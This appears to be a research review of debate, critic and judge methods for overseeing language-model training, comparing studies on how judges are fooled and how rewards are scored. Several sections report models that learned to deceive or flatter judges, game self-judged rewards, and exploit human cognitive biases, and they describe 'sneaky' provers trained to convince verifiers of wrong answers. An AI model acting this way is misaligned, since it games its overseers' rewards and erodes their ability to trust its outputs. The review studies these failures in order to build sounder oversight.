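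This makes it risky to apply the result to training. These critics could agree or disagree, and no reward depended on their choice, so their opinion carried information. A critic that earns reward only from rejections soon stops agreeing and gives the same opinion of every solution. A judge that had relied on that opinion would then have to weigh the arguments, which the Llama judge failed to do in the experiment by Wells and colleagues.

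### Does this count as debate?

A commenter on the post made a related objection. He argued that if the critic is free to agree, the game isn't adversarial and is closer to a grader with extra scaffolding, whereas scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than the supervisor) needs the adversarial version. Elasky and colleagues accept that their game is collaborative and plan to train models on both kinds. In their version, the players would compete for reward when they disagree and get nothing when they agree, except that both would lose if they agreed on a wrong answer. This gives the critic less reason to attack a correct solution, but it also raises a worry from 2018 again, that two players who gain by agreeing may settle on the same lie.

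He also suspected that macro-F1 gives debate an advantage because judges with balanced verdicts score higher on it, and judges in consultancy tend to agree with the proposer. The researchers checked this by calculating what judges with the same tendencies would score if they guessed at random. For the stronger Qwen pair on programming problems, random guessing would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That is a difference of one point, compared with the 14 points they had measured.

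They also used Youden's J, which is a − f, the rate at which the judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. It is zero for a judge that guesses at random, however often that judge accepts answers, and it is also the proposer's incentive to be right. For the same pair, they report that balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and on wrong answers, rose by 14.3 points, which means a − f rose by twice that, or almost 29 points. Ordinary accuracy rose by 7.6 points, and about three quarters of the solutions were correct, so nearly all of the change must have come from rejecting wrong solutions. A good critic can therefore greatly increase the proposer's incentive to be right, at least before training begins.

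### Why the findings on fixed critics differ

Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary debates with frozen critics did about as well as the single-player baseline or worse, and conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. They give this one sentence and no figures. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic did as well as an optimised one. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways:

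| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| How the proposer improves | Full training | Best of up to 20 solutions |
| Critiques behind each solution's score | One, in the published method | 50, averaged |
| Instructions to the fixed critic | Not reported | Attack and never concede |
| Strength of the fixed critic | Not reported | Well above the judge |
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Programming, grid puzzles, formal proofs |

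The most important difference is probably how strongly the proposer is optimized against the critic. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form another fixed source of reward, which Kenton and colleagues would expect strong enough training to exploit. Best-of-N can't test this, because choosing the best of n solutions makes any solution at most n times as likely as before. If one solution in 100,000 originally contained remarks in the judge's voice, the best of 20 would contain them at most once in 5,000 times, even if they fooled the judge every time. The proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained came to write such remarks in almost every answer. A trained proposer can also use a trick it learned on one question to answer others, whereas the tree treats each question separately.

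Arcadia Alignment acknowledges both limitations and suggests that optimising the critic may help only once the proposer has learned to exploit a fixed one. In some of their results, accuracy with a critic was just beginning to dip at the highest levels of selection. If that is the start of a decline, both findings could be correct, because a fixed critic could be good enough early in training but fail later.

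In the tree, the score for an "ordinary" critic is also an average over 50 critiques. If the judge's scores for a solution have a standard deviation of 0.3 across critiques, the average of 50 has a standard deviation of about 0.04. A proposer in training usually learns from one critique per solution, so its reward is much noisier. This noise tends to cancel out over many steps, so it might explain why a frozen critic would help more slowly in real training, but not why it wouldn't help at all.

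The critic's starting point may explain more. Arcadia Alignment told its critic that it was forbidden to concede. Many of the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues began with the honest-broker prompt and often conceded early on. If their frozen critics did the same, those critics would have kept reassuring the judge about solutions whose flaws they had missed, which could easily be worse than having no critic. Training may therefore have helped partly by making the critic attack, which a blunter prompt can do without training.

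The critic's ability relative to the judge could also matter. Sonnet 4.6 is much stronger than the open models that judged it. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained started out slightly worse than their judge at solving the problems, so an untrained copy might have given the judge little useful information. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit in that situation. Kenton and colleagues' model learned to recognise wrong solutions when they trained it on the answer key. Training might therefore be necessary only when the critic starts with no more knowledge than the judge. But the researchers don't say which models they called through an API as frozen critics in the preliminary runs.

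One experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would train a proposer against each of three critics, keeping the problems and the judge the same: a frozen copy of the starting model, a frozen copy of the critic from the end of an earlier debate run, and a critic that trains alongside the proposer. If the frozen trained critic works as well as the one still training, the critic's skill is what matters, and a developer could train one critic and reuse it. If the frozen trained critic helps at first but accuracy then falls, the critic has to keep adapting. Wells and colleagues list a fixed critic among the comparisons they most want to make.

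## What makes a judge harder to fool?

A critic can point out a mistake, but the judge still has to recognise it. Some of the clearest evidence about how judges fail comes from training without a critic, where one model both writes and judges the answers.

### A model that judges its own answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on grade-school arithmetic problems. In each round, a four-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play because the same model writes and judges the answers, but no model argues against them.

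After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its own answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%. About 20% of the answers were correct, the same as before training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy did not grow, so the judge's verdicts caused the problem, not DPO.

The mistakes also fooled models that had taken no part in the training. In this table, a − f is again the rate at which a judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones:

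| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | a − f, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 points |
| Panel of the first three, all of which must accept | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 points |

These figures come from the panel's best of three training runs. Across all three, the panel was accepting 65% of wrong answers on average by the end.

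The accepted mistakes were short, tidy solutions with wrong arithmetic, unlike the flattering commentary that Kenton and colleagues found. Zhou argues that a judge without an answer key rates how plausible an answer looks, and that different models rate the same answers as plausible.

The model's accuracy was so low because Zhou had switched off its reasoning and asked for a brief answer in a fixed format. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. With reasoning switched on, accuracy was about 84% and the judge overstated it by only 9 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The overstatement was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept, so it is a poor measure of how good the judge was.

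When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both author and judge, three of five runs showed the same inflation and the other two showed none.

### Answering before judging

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject any answer it was unsure about, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the proposer's answer as accepted only if they matched. With this change, the judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the proposer's answer throughout. Both figures come from a sample of 128 test questions.

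A judge that reads a finished solution tends to follow it, even when told to work independently. Wang's judge, for example, accepted a solution that got a simple sum wrong. To match that answer under Zhou's rule, it would have had to make the same slip in its own addition. In general, if the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Therefore

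f ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the share of problems the judge solves correctly, counting only those that the proposer gets wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, so f could be at most about 7%. The measured rate was lower still because two wrong answers to the same problem usually differ.

An acceptance rate of 71.9% is far above that limit, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently when Zhou only told it to. Elasky and colleagues saw something similar with their stronger judges, which mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, except when they had no arguments to read and worked out the answer themselves.

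The improvement may come partly from extra computation, not only from the order of the steps. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that had to solve the problem could reason first and write up to 2,048. But allowing a judge to reason at length doesn't ensure that it will. Kenton and colleagues' judge could do so, but its replies became short and superficial as the proposer learned to reassure it.

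Zhou also used independent answers as the training reward, this time hiding the proposer's answer from the judge. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the model found nothing to exploit, but the model's accuracy didn't improve. This result isn't strong evidence against the method, because two rounds of training on the true answers raised accuracy by only three points.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

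On harder tasks, the same rule can backfire. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and then kept whichever program the judge liked best. Fewer than 30% of the chosen programs passed the hidden tests. The judge no longer had a single number to compare, so it committed to a solution of its own before rating the program. This table shows how far its acceptance rate exceeded the share of programs that really worked:

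| Judge | Ordinary judging | After committing to its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B (the model that wrote the programs) | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 38 points | 23 points |

Most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. The same model had written the programs, so it probably made many of the same mistakes in both and treated the agreement as evidence that the programs were correct. The limit on f is weak here, because if a judge solves only 30% of the problems that the proposer gets wrong, f could be as high as 70%.

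A judge's overall accuracy can make the limit on f look lower than it is. Suppose the proposer solves three quarters of the problems and the judge solves two thirds. Hard problems tend to be hard for both, so the judge might solve 80% of the problems the proposer gets right but only 27% of those it gets wrong. The limit on f is then 73%, not the 33% implied by the judge's overall accuracy. The judge would also reject the 20% of correct answers that it couldn't reach itself. As the proposer improves beyond the judge, more of its correct answers fall into this group.

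Zhou's remedy therefore works best when the judge is better at the task than the proposer, whereas debate is meant for the opposite situation. In the main experiment, the judge solved 93% of the problems and the proposer about 20%. A developer with such a judge could use its answers as an answer key. The matching rule also requires answers that are easy to compare, and proofs and research reports have no single answer to match.

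The study is a preprint by a single author, and it doesn't test debate. Zhou points out that an opponent might expose errors that a lone judge misses. On a problem the judge can't solve, a critic could point to one wrong step that the judge can check. It's unclear whether a judge that has already committed to a wrong answer would accept the criticism.

### Giving the judge time to reason

Kenton and colleagues' judge was easier to fool when they took away its reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether more reasoning makes a judge harder to fool on open-ended requests, such as short essays, that have no answer key. They treated the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores, from 0 to 9, and then served as judges while three other models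 trained for up to 1,200 steps. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, in a style they had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b.

Every model trained with a judge that didn't reason eventually earned high scores from that judge but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, both scores rose together, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the researchers read the outputs and found that these models had learned to earn their scores by deceiving gpt-oss-120b, and that the same deception worked on other model judges.

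A high score from gpt-oss-120b therefore did not prove that an answer was good. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses too. If so, answers that fooled these judges would probably also fool gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating gpt-oss-120b, got high scores only from their own judge, which fits this explanation.

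Tests of the judges before training would not have predicted these differences. One judge with 14 billion parameters didn't reason, but was given a list of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request. On existing answers, it scored 89.7 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect, and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet the model trained with the first judge learned to exploit it in the usual way, while the model trained with the reasoning judge got much higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. A fixed test includes only mistakes that models already make, and a model in training can find new ones that the judge will accept.

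Judges that reasoned for about 980 tokens before scoring also led to higher scores from gpt-oss-120b than those that reasoned for about 200 or 43. But with the longer reasoning, running the judge took as many processors as training the model. And because gpt-oss-120b could be deceived, it is hard to say how much of the improvement was real.

### People and models judging the same debates

Two studies from October 2026 look at human judges. In the first, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro and colleagues, people chose between two statements, for example that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or that it merely supported early research. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate in which each side made three short speeches.

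The rise means 15 more correct answers among 92 people. The sample is small, but the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The debates seemed to help most when people had been unsure beforehand, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

People who were more confident after the debate were more likely to be right. In the pooled data from this experiment and a similar one with group discussion, 61.3% of people chose correctly. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% did. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, but this would mean discarding almost three quarters of all verdicts. Debaters trained this way would also learn to make judges confident, and confidence might then stop predicting accuracy.

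The models' results varied much more. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 but cut that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemini 3 Flash went from 92.9% to 96.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that a debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and the larger models probably knew many of these facts already. Most of them were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate. In the 2024 results of Khan and colleagues, people beat model judges in every format, but those questions were about stories that neither kind of judge could read.

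Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to adopt a false belief about the topic, to compare them with people who hold mistaken views. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. They acknowledge that this may conflict with the instruction to hold a belief, so the results may partly measure how each model resolves the conflict.

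The evidence for debate is more favourable when judges hold real beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions on COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Both groups judged claims more accurately after debates than after consultancy. The benefit was larger for judges with mainstream views than for sceptical judges, who most needed correction.

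### When one side exploits the judge's biases

The debaters in those studies had not practised on their judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side deliberately exploits weaknesses in human judgment. The experiment used four detective stories with known solutions. Two models debated which of two suspects was guilty, using only facts from the story. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, earning a small bonus if they were correct.

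In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to appeal to a known bias, such as the preference for long speeches, which word limits are meant to counter. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. The evidence available to both sides stayed the same.

On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% when it used the rewriting and about 41% when its opponent did. The researchers tried four kinds of bias, with estimated effects between 7.1 and 11.1 points. None was statistically significant alone, so the results support a general effect but don't show which bias matters most.

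Before showing the manipulative arguments to people, the researchers tried them on six model judges and kept only those that moved at least one judge in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. This selection overestimates how much manipulative styles matter in ordinary arguments. It is closer to what happens in training, which also keeps whatever works on the judge. Training does this over thousands of attempts and on the actual judge, so the effect could be larger there.

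Self-play also differs from the experiment in that both debaters are copies of one model, so both would learn the same style. If the style helps them equally, neither gains an advantage, although the judge might find the evidence harder to see. The study never let both sides manipulate at once. A style that helps weak arguments more than strong ones would be more worrying, because it would narrow the gap between a and f.

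People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about manipulation after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers take this as a sign that speaking order affects people. But each story had a fixed speaking order. That side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may just have been easier to solve.

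The two October studies are compatible, because debate can help people on average and still favour the more manipulative side. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues compared debates with and without manipulation. The second study had no group that judged without a debate, so it can't show whether manipulated debates were better or worse than no debate. Its participants were right only about half the time overall, no better than guessing between two suspects, but the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers found most suspicious.

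### Why a majority vote can't remove shared errors

If one judge is unreliable, a developer could ask several and take a majority vote. This works well when the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. Three independent judges reach the wrong verdict only if at least two err on the same question, which happens 10.4% of the time.

Now suppose that one question in ten fools every judge, and that the judges err independently on the rest, often enough to make each one right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right this often:

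| | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges | Very many judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 80% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 100% |
| One question in ten fools everyone | 80% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 90% |

Adding judges removes independent errors but not the errors the judges share. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent judges is right 35% of the time.

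Measurements suggest that language models share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses this as the number of independent judges whose votes would carry the same information:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

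In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a different set of ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a model built to make decisions. On 83 questions that the decision model got wrong with high confidence, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times.

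People also share errors. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human supervision. Adding more people who make the same error would not correct it.

### Do diverse panels help?

Shared errors are especially dangerous in a debate because the debaters influence which claims the judge has to settle. According to Carro and colleagues, the theoretical paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) concludes that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. It also stresses that a judge must be reliable on any claim a debater can steer the game towards, not just on average. If an argument has a million final claims and the judge is right about 99.9% of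 them, the judge errs on 1,000, and a dishonest debater needs to reach only one of those. A jury helps if most of its members get that claim right.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel, though none judged trained debaters. When they combined people's verdicts by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. Most of that rise came from the debate rather than the voting, since individuals in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. Giving confident people more weight raised the groups' accuracy to 65.3%, but discussion after the debate did not improve it.

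The model panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold the true belief and others the false one. True believers had a majority of one in half of the panels, and false believers had a majority of one in the other half. After the debate, the majority vote was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. Neither the debate nor the extra judges improved accuracy significantly. Accuracy would be near 50% if most panels voted for the belief that most of their members started with.

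Discussion lowered these panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to agree. Judges tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, a lone judge with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to it 17.7% of the time.

In panels of seven judges that mixed five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while it slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges. With three judges, the advantage of a mixed panel was smaller and could have been due to chance. The members of the mixed panels also had different personas, with invented ages and backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from using different models. The researchers tested mixed panels only with discussion, so it isn't clear whether a simple vote, which takes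 less compute, would benefit too.

Zhou is a harder test because its answers came from a model trained to please a judge. The strict panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than the 57% that Llama accepted alone. Shared errors explain only part of the panel's high acceptance rate. The judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of wrong answers, so even if their errors were independent, all three would accept about 47% of them. Each judge was too lenient for any way of combining them to help much.

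Zhou then trained the model directly on the panel's verdicts. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a fourth judge, Qwen3 14B, which wasn't used in the reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%. Qwen3 14B had accepted 77% after the model was trained against a single judge.

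## Can the game be scored by something other than a judge's opinion?

Even a better judge rewards debaters for influencing its opinion. Some researchers have instead built games in which known answers, an outside check or fixed rules determine who earns the reward. This makes the reward harder to exploit but limits the tasks on which a model can train.

### Known answers

A developer with an answer key could train on it directly, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but this can make a model's solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each question in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds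 to check each solution became slower and less accurate than they had been with solutions from before training.

Their remedy is the prover-verifier game. The verifier is a small model that acts as the judge. The prover is a larger model that plays two roles under different prompts. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, while the sneaky prover should write wrong solutions that convince it. Each round has two phases:

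1. The verifier trains on solutions labelled right or wrong, half of each, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover trains in both roles by reinforcement learning against that verifier, on a separate half of the problems.

Both models then return to their original weights for the next round. Only the verifier's training data changes. It now contains solutions from the latest prover, including wrong ones that fooled the previous verifier.

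The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score lies above the average for the same problem and role. If a solution scores 1.5 above average, for example, the rewards are:

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover, 1.5 above average | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Sneaky prover, 1.5 above average | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Either prover, average or below | −1 | −1 |

The answer key determines whether a convincing solution is rewarded or penalized, and the verifier's score determines only by how much. A helpful prover that fools the verifier with a wrong answer therefore gets a larger penalty the more convincing it is, whereas in the single-player baseline it would get a larger reward.

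The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with separately trained provers, including some rewarded only for convincing the verifier. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute stayed exploitable until round 4. The method seemed to need a moderate compute gap, because training became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. The researchers say poorly chosen training settings could also explain those two failures.

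People also found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. But the helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model might avoid it by reasoning in one text and writing a separate proof for the reader. Sharing weights with the sneaky prover may also have reduced the helpful prover's accuracy, since that accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

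Unlike most debate training, this game trains the judge on the mistakes that fooled it. But both phases require the correct answers, and no opponent can reply to the prover.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) uses an answer key to teach a model to weigh conflicting arguments. Its "debate" is a cooperative exchange in which several copies of a model read one another's solutions and then vote on an answer. To train for this, the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and earns +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. The algorithm then puts two of the solutions into a new prompt, and the model reconsiders the problem and earns +1 or −1 again. In one version, the algorithm picks one solution with the model's most common answer and one with its second most common, and puts them in random order so that the model can't learn to trust whichever comes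 first.

The researchers explain the value of this practice with a model of how opinions spread. If agents only move towards their neighbours' answers, discussion doesn't raise the expected share of correct beliefs, and any gain comes from voting. Discussion helps only if each agent can tell good reasoning from bad. Even then, the benefit shrinks with each round, and the agents' answers become more alike, which makes the vote less useful. They report that their training improved the accuracy of both the group and a single model. Agents aren't rewarded for persuading anyone, so there is no judge to exploit, but the method works only on tasks that RLVR could already handle.

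### An outside check on one objection

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, don't need an answer key for a whole text, only a way to check one claim at a time. One of their examples is a biography of Michael Jackson. Suppose the proposer writes that he was born in 1960. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The critic reads the biography and names the year of birth as a likely mistake.
2. An outside program checks that the claim appears in the biography and compares it with Wikipedia, which gives 1958.
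3. The claim fails, so the critic earns 1 and the proposer 0. If the year had been right, the proposer would have earned 1 and the critic 0.

A text is fully correct only if every claim in it passes the check. A perfect critic would always pick a false claim if there was one, so checking only the claim it picked would give the same result as checking them all.

Now suppose the critic instead attacks the statement that Jackson was born in Gary, Indiana, and calls it a catastrophic error. The program finds that the statement is true, and the critic earns nothing. Alarming language can't help because the program doesn't take it into account. In general, let q be the chance that the claim under attack is false, d the chance that the check catches a false claim, and e the chance that it fails a true one. The critic's average reward is

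reward = q × d + (1 − q) × e.

With a perfect check, d is 1 and e is 0, so the reward is q, and the critic can raise it only by finding more real mistakes. If the check is a coin toss, d and e are both 0.5, and a bluff is rewarded as often as a sound objection. When Wu and colleagues replaced the check's results with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. Predictable errors could be worse than random ones. If some Wikipedia pages were wrong, a critic could learn to attack true claims that those pages contradict.

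These are the results for biographies of eight sentences, written by a model with eight billion parameters about people it hadn't trained on:

| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Scores from a fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
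| Critic picks the fact to check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic helped mainly by cutting the number of checks by a factor of 5.7. The biographies were slightly more accurate than with exhaustive checking but contained slightly fewer correct facts.

For programming, the critic proposes a test case that the program may fail. Training this way raised the average score on a set of standard tests from 50.8 to 53.2 for one starting model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Training on a fixed list of tests, with about eleven times as many problems, reached 52.3 and 55.9.

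Wu and colleagues also tried freezing the critic, and the proposer learned to avoid the mistakes that critic looked for. In the biographies, about 81% of the facts the frozen critic questioned were true, compared with about 60% for a critic that kept training. The proposer trained against the frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts, 82.5% against 81.7%, but it got there by writing less, averaging 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the proposer scored 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems. The biographies provide stronger evidence, and they support Kenton and colleagues' finding that the critic needs to train alongside the proposer.

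The method can only catch flaws that a program can check by looking up a fact or running code. A biography that leaves out Jackson's albums makes no false statement about them, so the critic has nothing to attack. The proposer can therefore always lower its risk by saying less. The critic also has nothing to attack when true statements together give a misleading impression.

### The rules of a game

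In noughts and crosses, the board shows who has won. Training on such games is useful only if the skills carry over to other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues tested this with five starting models. They compared self-play on their three games with imitation of 25,000 game transcripts from a stronger model. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
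|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did best every time, although none of the games involved the subjects covered by the tests. The researchers looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. In the simplified poker game, a player with the lowest card might work out that calling a bet loses two chips and folding loses one. Late in training, such calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the mathematics solutions. Case-by-case analysis carried over to mathematics better, appearing in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions.

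The gains were much smaller for the last two models, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason. So some of the improvement in the others may be general habits that ordinary training also teaches. Imitation alone gave the two Qwen models more than half of their gain, so competition can't be the only cause.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SpyRL to bring scoring by fixed rules closer to open-ended work. Five copies of a model summarise the same report, but one copy, the spy, receives it with a fifth of the text hidden. All five then read the summaries and vote on which copy is the spy. Because the program assigned the spy, it can check the votes and reward the correct ones without judging which summary is best.

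The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. If the spy gets S votes, the other four writers get an average of M, and one of those four gets m, the rewards are

spy's reward = −β(S − M)

other writer's reward = β(S − M)/4 − λ(m − M),

where β and λ are constants. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, two of the other writers get one each, and the last two get none. M is then 0.5. The spy's reward is −2.5, the writers with one vote get 0.125 each, and those with none get 1.125. The rewards add up to zero, and a writer with the full report still gains by looking better informed than the others.

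Only the voters' rewards are verifiable, although Wang and colleagues describe the writers' rewards that way too. A comment in their pseudocode calls the writers' rewards "non-verifiable". A writer could still learn to look well informed without writing a better summary, for instance by including many precise figures. The voters get constant practice at spotting missing information, which should make them harder to fool than a frozen judge. When the researchers froze the voters in a mathematics version of the game, accuracy on one test stalled at 72.3%, compared with 79.5% when voters and writers both trained. But the voters are copies of one model, so they may share errors, like many judge panels.

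The writing did improve. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories and other texts, and preferred SpyRL's to the untrained model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another. GPT-4o also judged SpyRL against a model trained directly on GPT-4o's scores. SpyRL won 48.9% and 48.2% of the time, which is close to a tie, even though GPT-4o's judgments may be biased toward the other model.

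Skills carried over only between similar tasks. The next table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the untrained one on a task it hadn't trained on, so 50% means no change:

| Trained on | Tested on summaries | Tested on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 52–56% | Not applicable |
| Summaries | Not applicable | 59% |
| Mathematics | 42–46% | 41% |

Training on the mathematics version made the model a worse writer. *SPIRAL* found that training on games can improve a model's mathematics, but it didn't test writing or persuasion. So a developer can't assume that training on tasks with clear winners will improve a model's open-ended arguments.

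### When the questions have no definite answer

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows how self-play can fail when neither the questions nor the rewards have a firm basis. One copy of a model wrote a short Python program and an input, and a second copy predicted what the program would print. In some runs, the second copy earned reward for matching the real output. In others, it answered 16 times, and each answer's reward was the share of the 16 that agreed with it.

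A filter ran every program twice and admitted it to training only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. The researchers repeated the experiment with the filter switched off, and again in a simple language for arithmetic whose programs can't give varying outputs:

| Language | Source of the reward | Accuracy before training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
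| Python | Real output | 14% | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Python | Agreement | 14% | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |
| Simple language | Real output | 53% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Simple language | Agreement | 53% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, the agreement reward led the model to give the same wrong answer every time. A program that crashes or prints a random number has no correct output to predict, but 16 copies of the model can still agree on an answer. Once they do, every answer earns the full reward and every advantage is zero, so the reward can't correct the model. In Python, even the real output didn't help, because many programs printed something different on each run.

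Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of questions matters more than the design of the reward. Even the agreement reward worked well when the questions were filtered. But it succeeded only with the filter, which is itself an outside check because it runs the programs to establish that each question has one answer.

When the filter admitted 5% of the faulty programs, the agreement reward began to overstate accuracy during training, but accuracy on the test questions barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of them, but fell to 0.4% when it admitted 40%. At that point the filter still accepted every sound program and rejected 60% of the faulty ones. In the terms used for judges, a − f was 60 points, which would normally be a strong signal. But the model wrote its own questions, so it could produce more and more faulty programs. If nine in ten of its programs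 are faulty and the filter admits 40% of those, faulty programs make up 78% of the training set.

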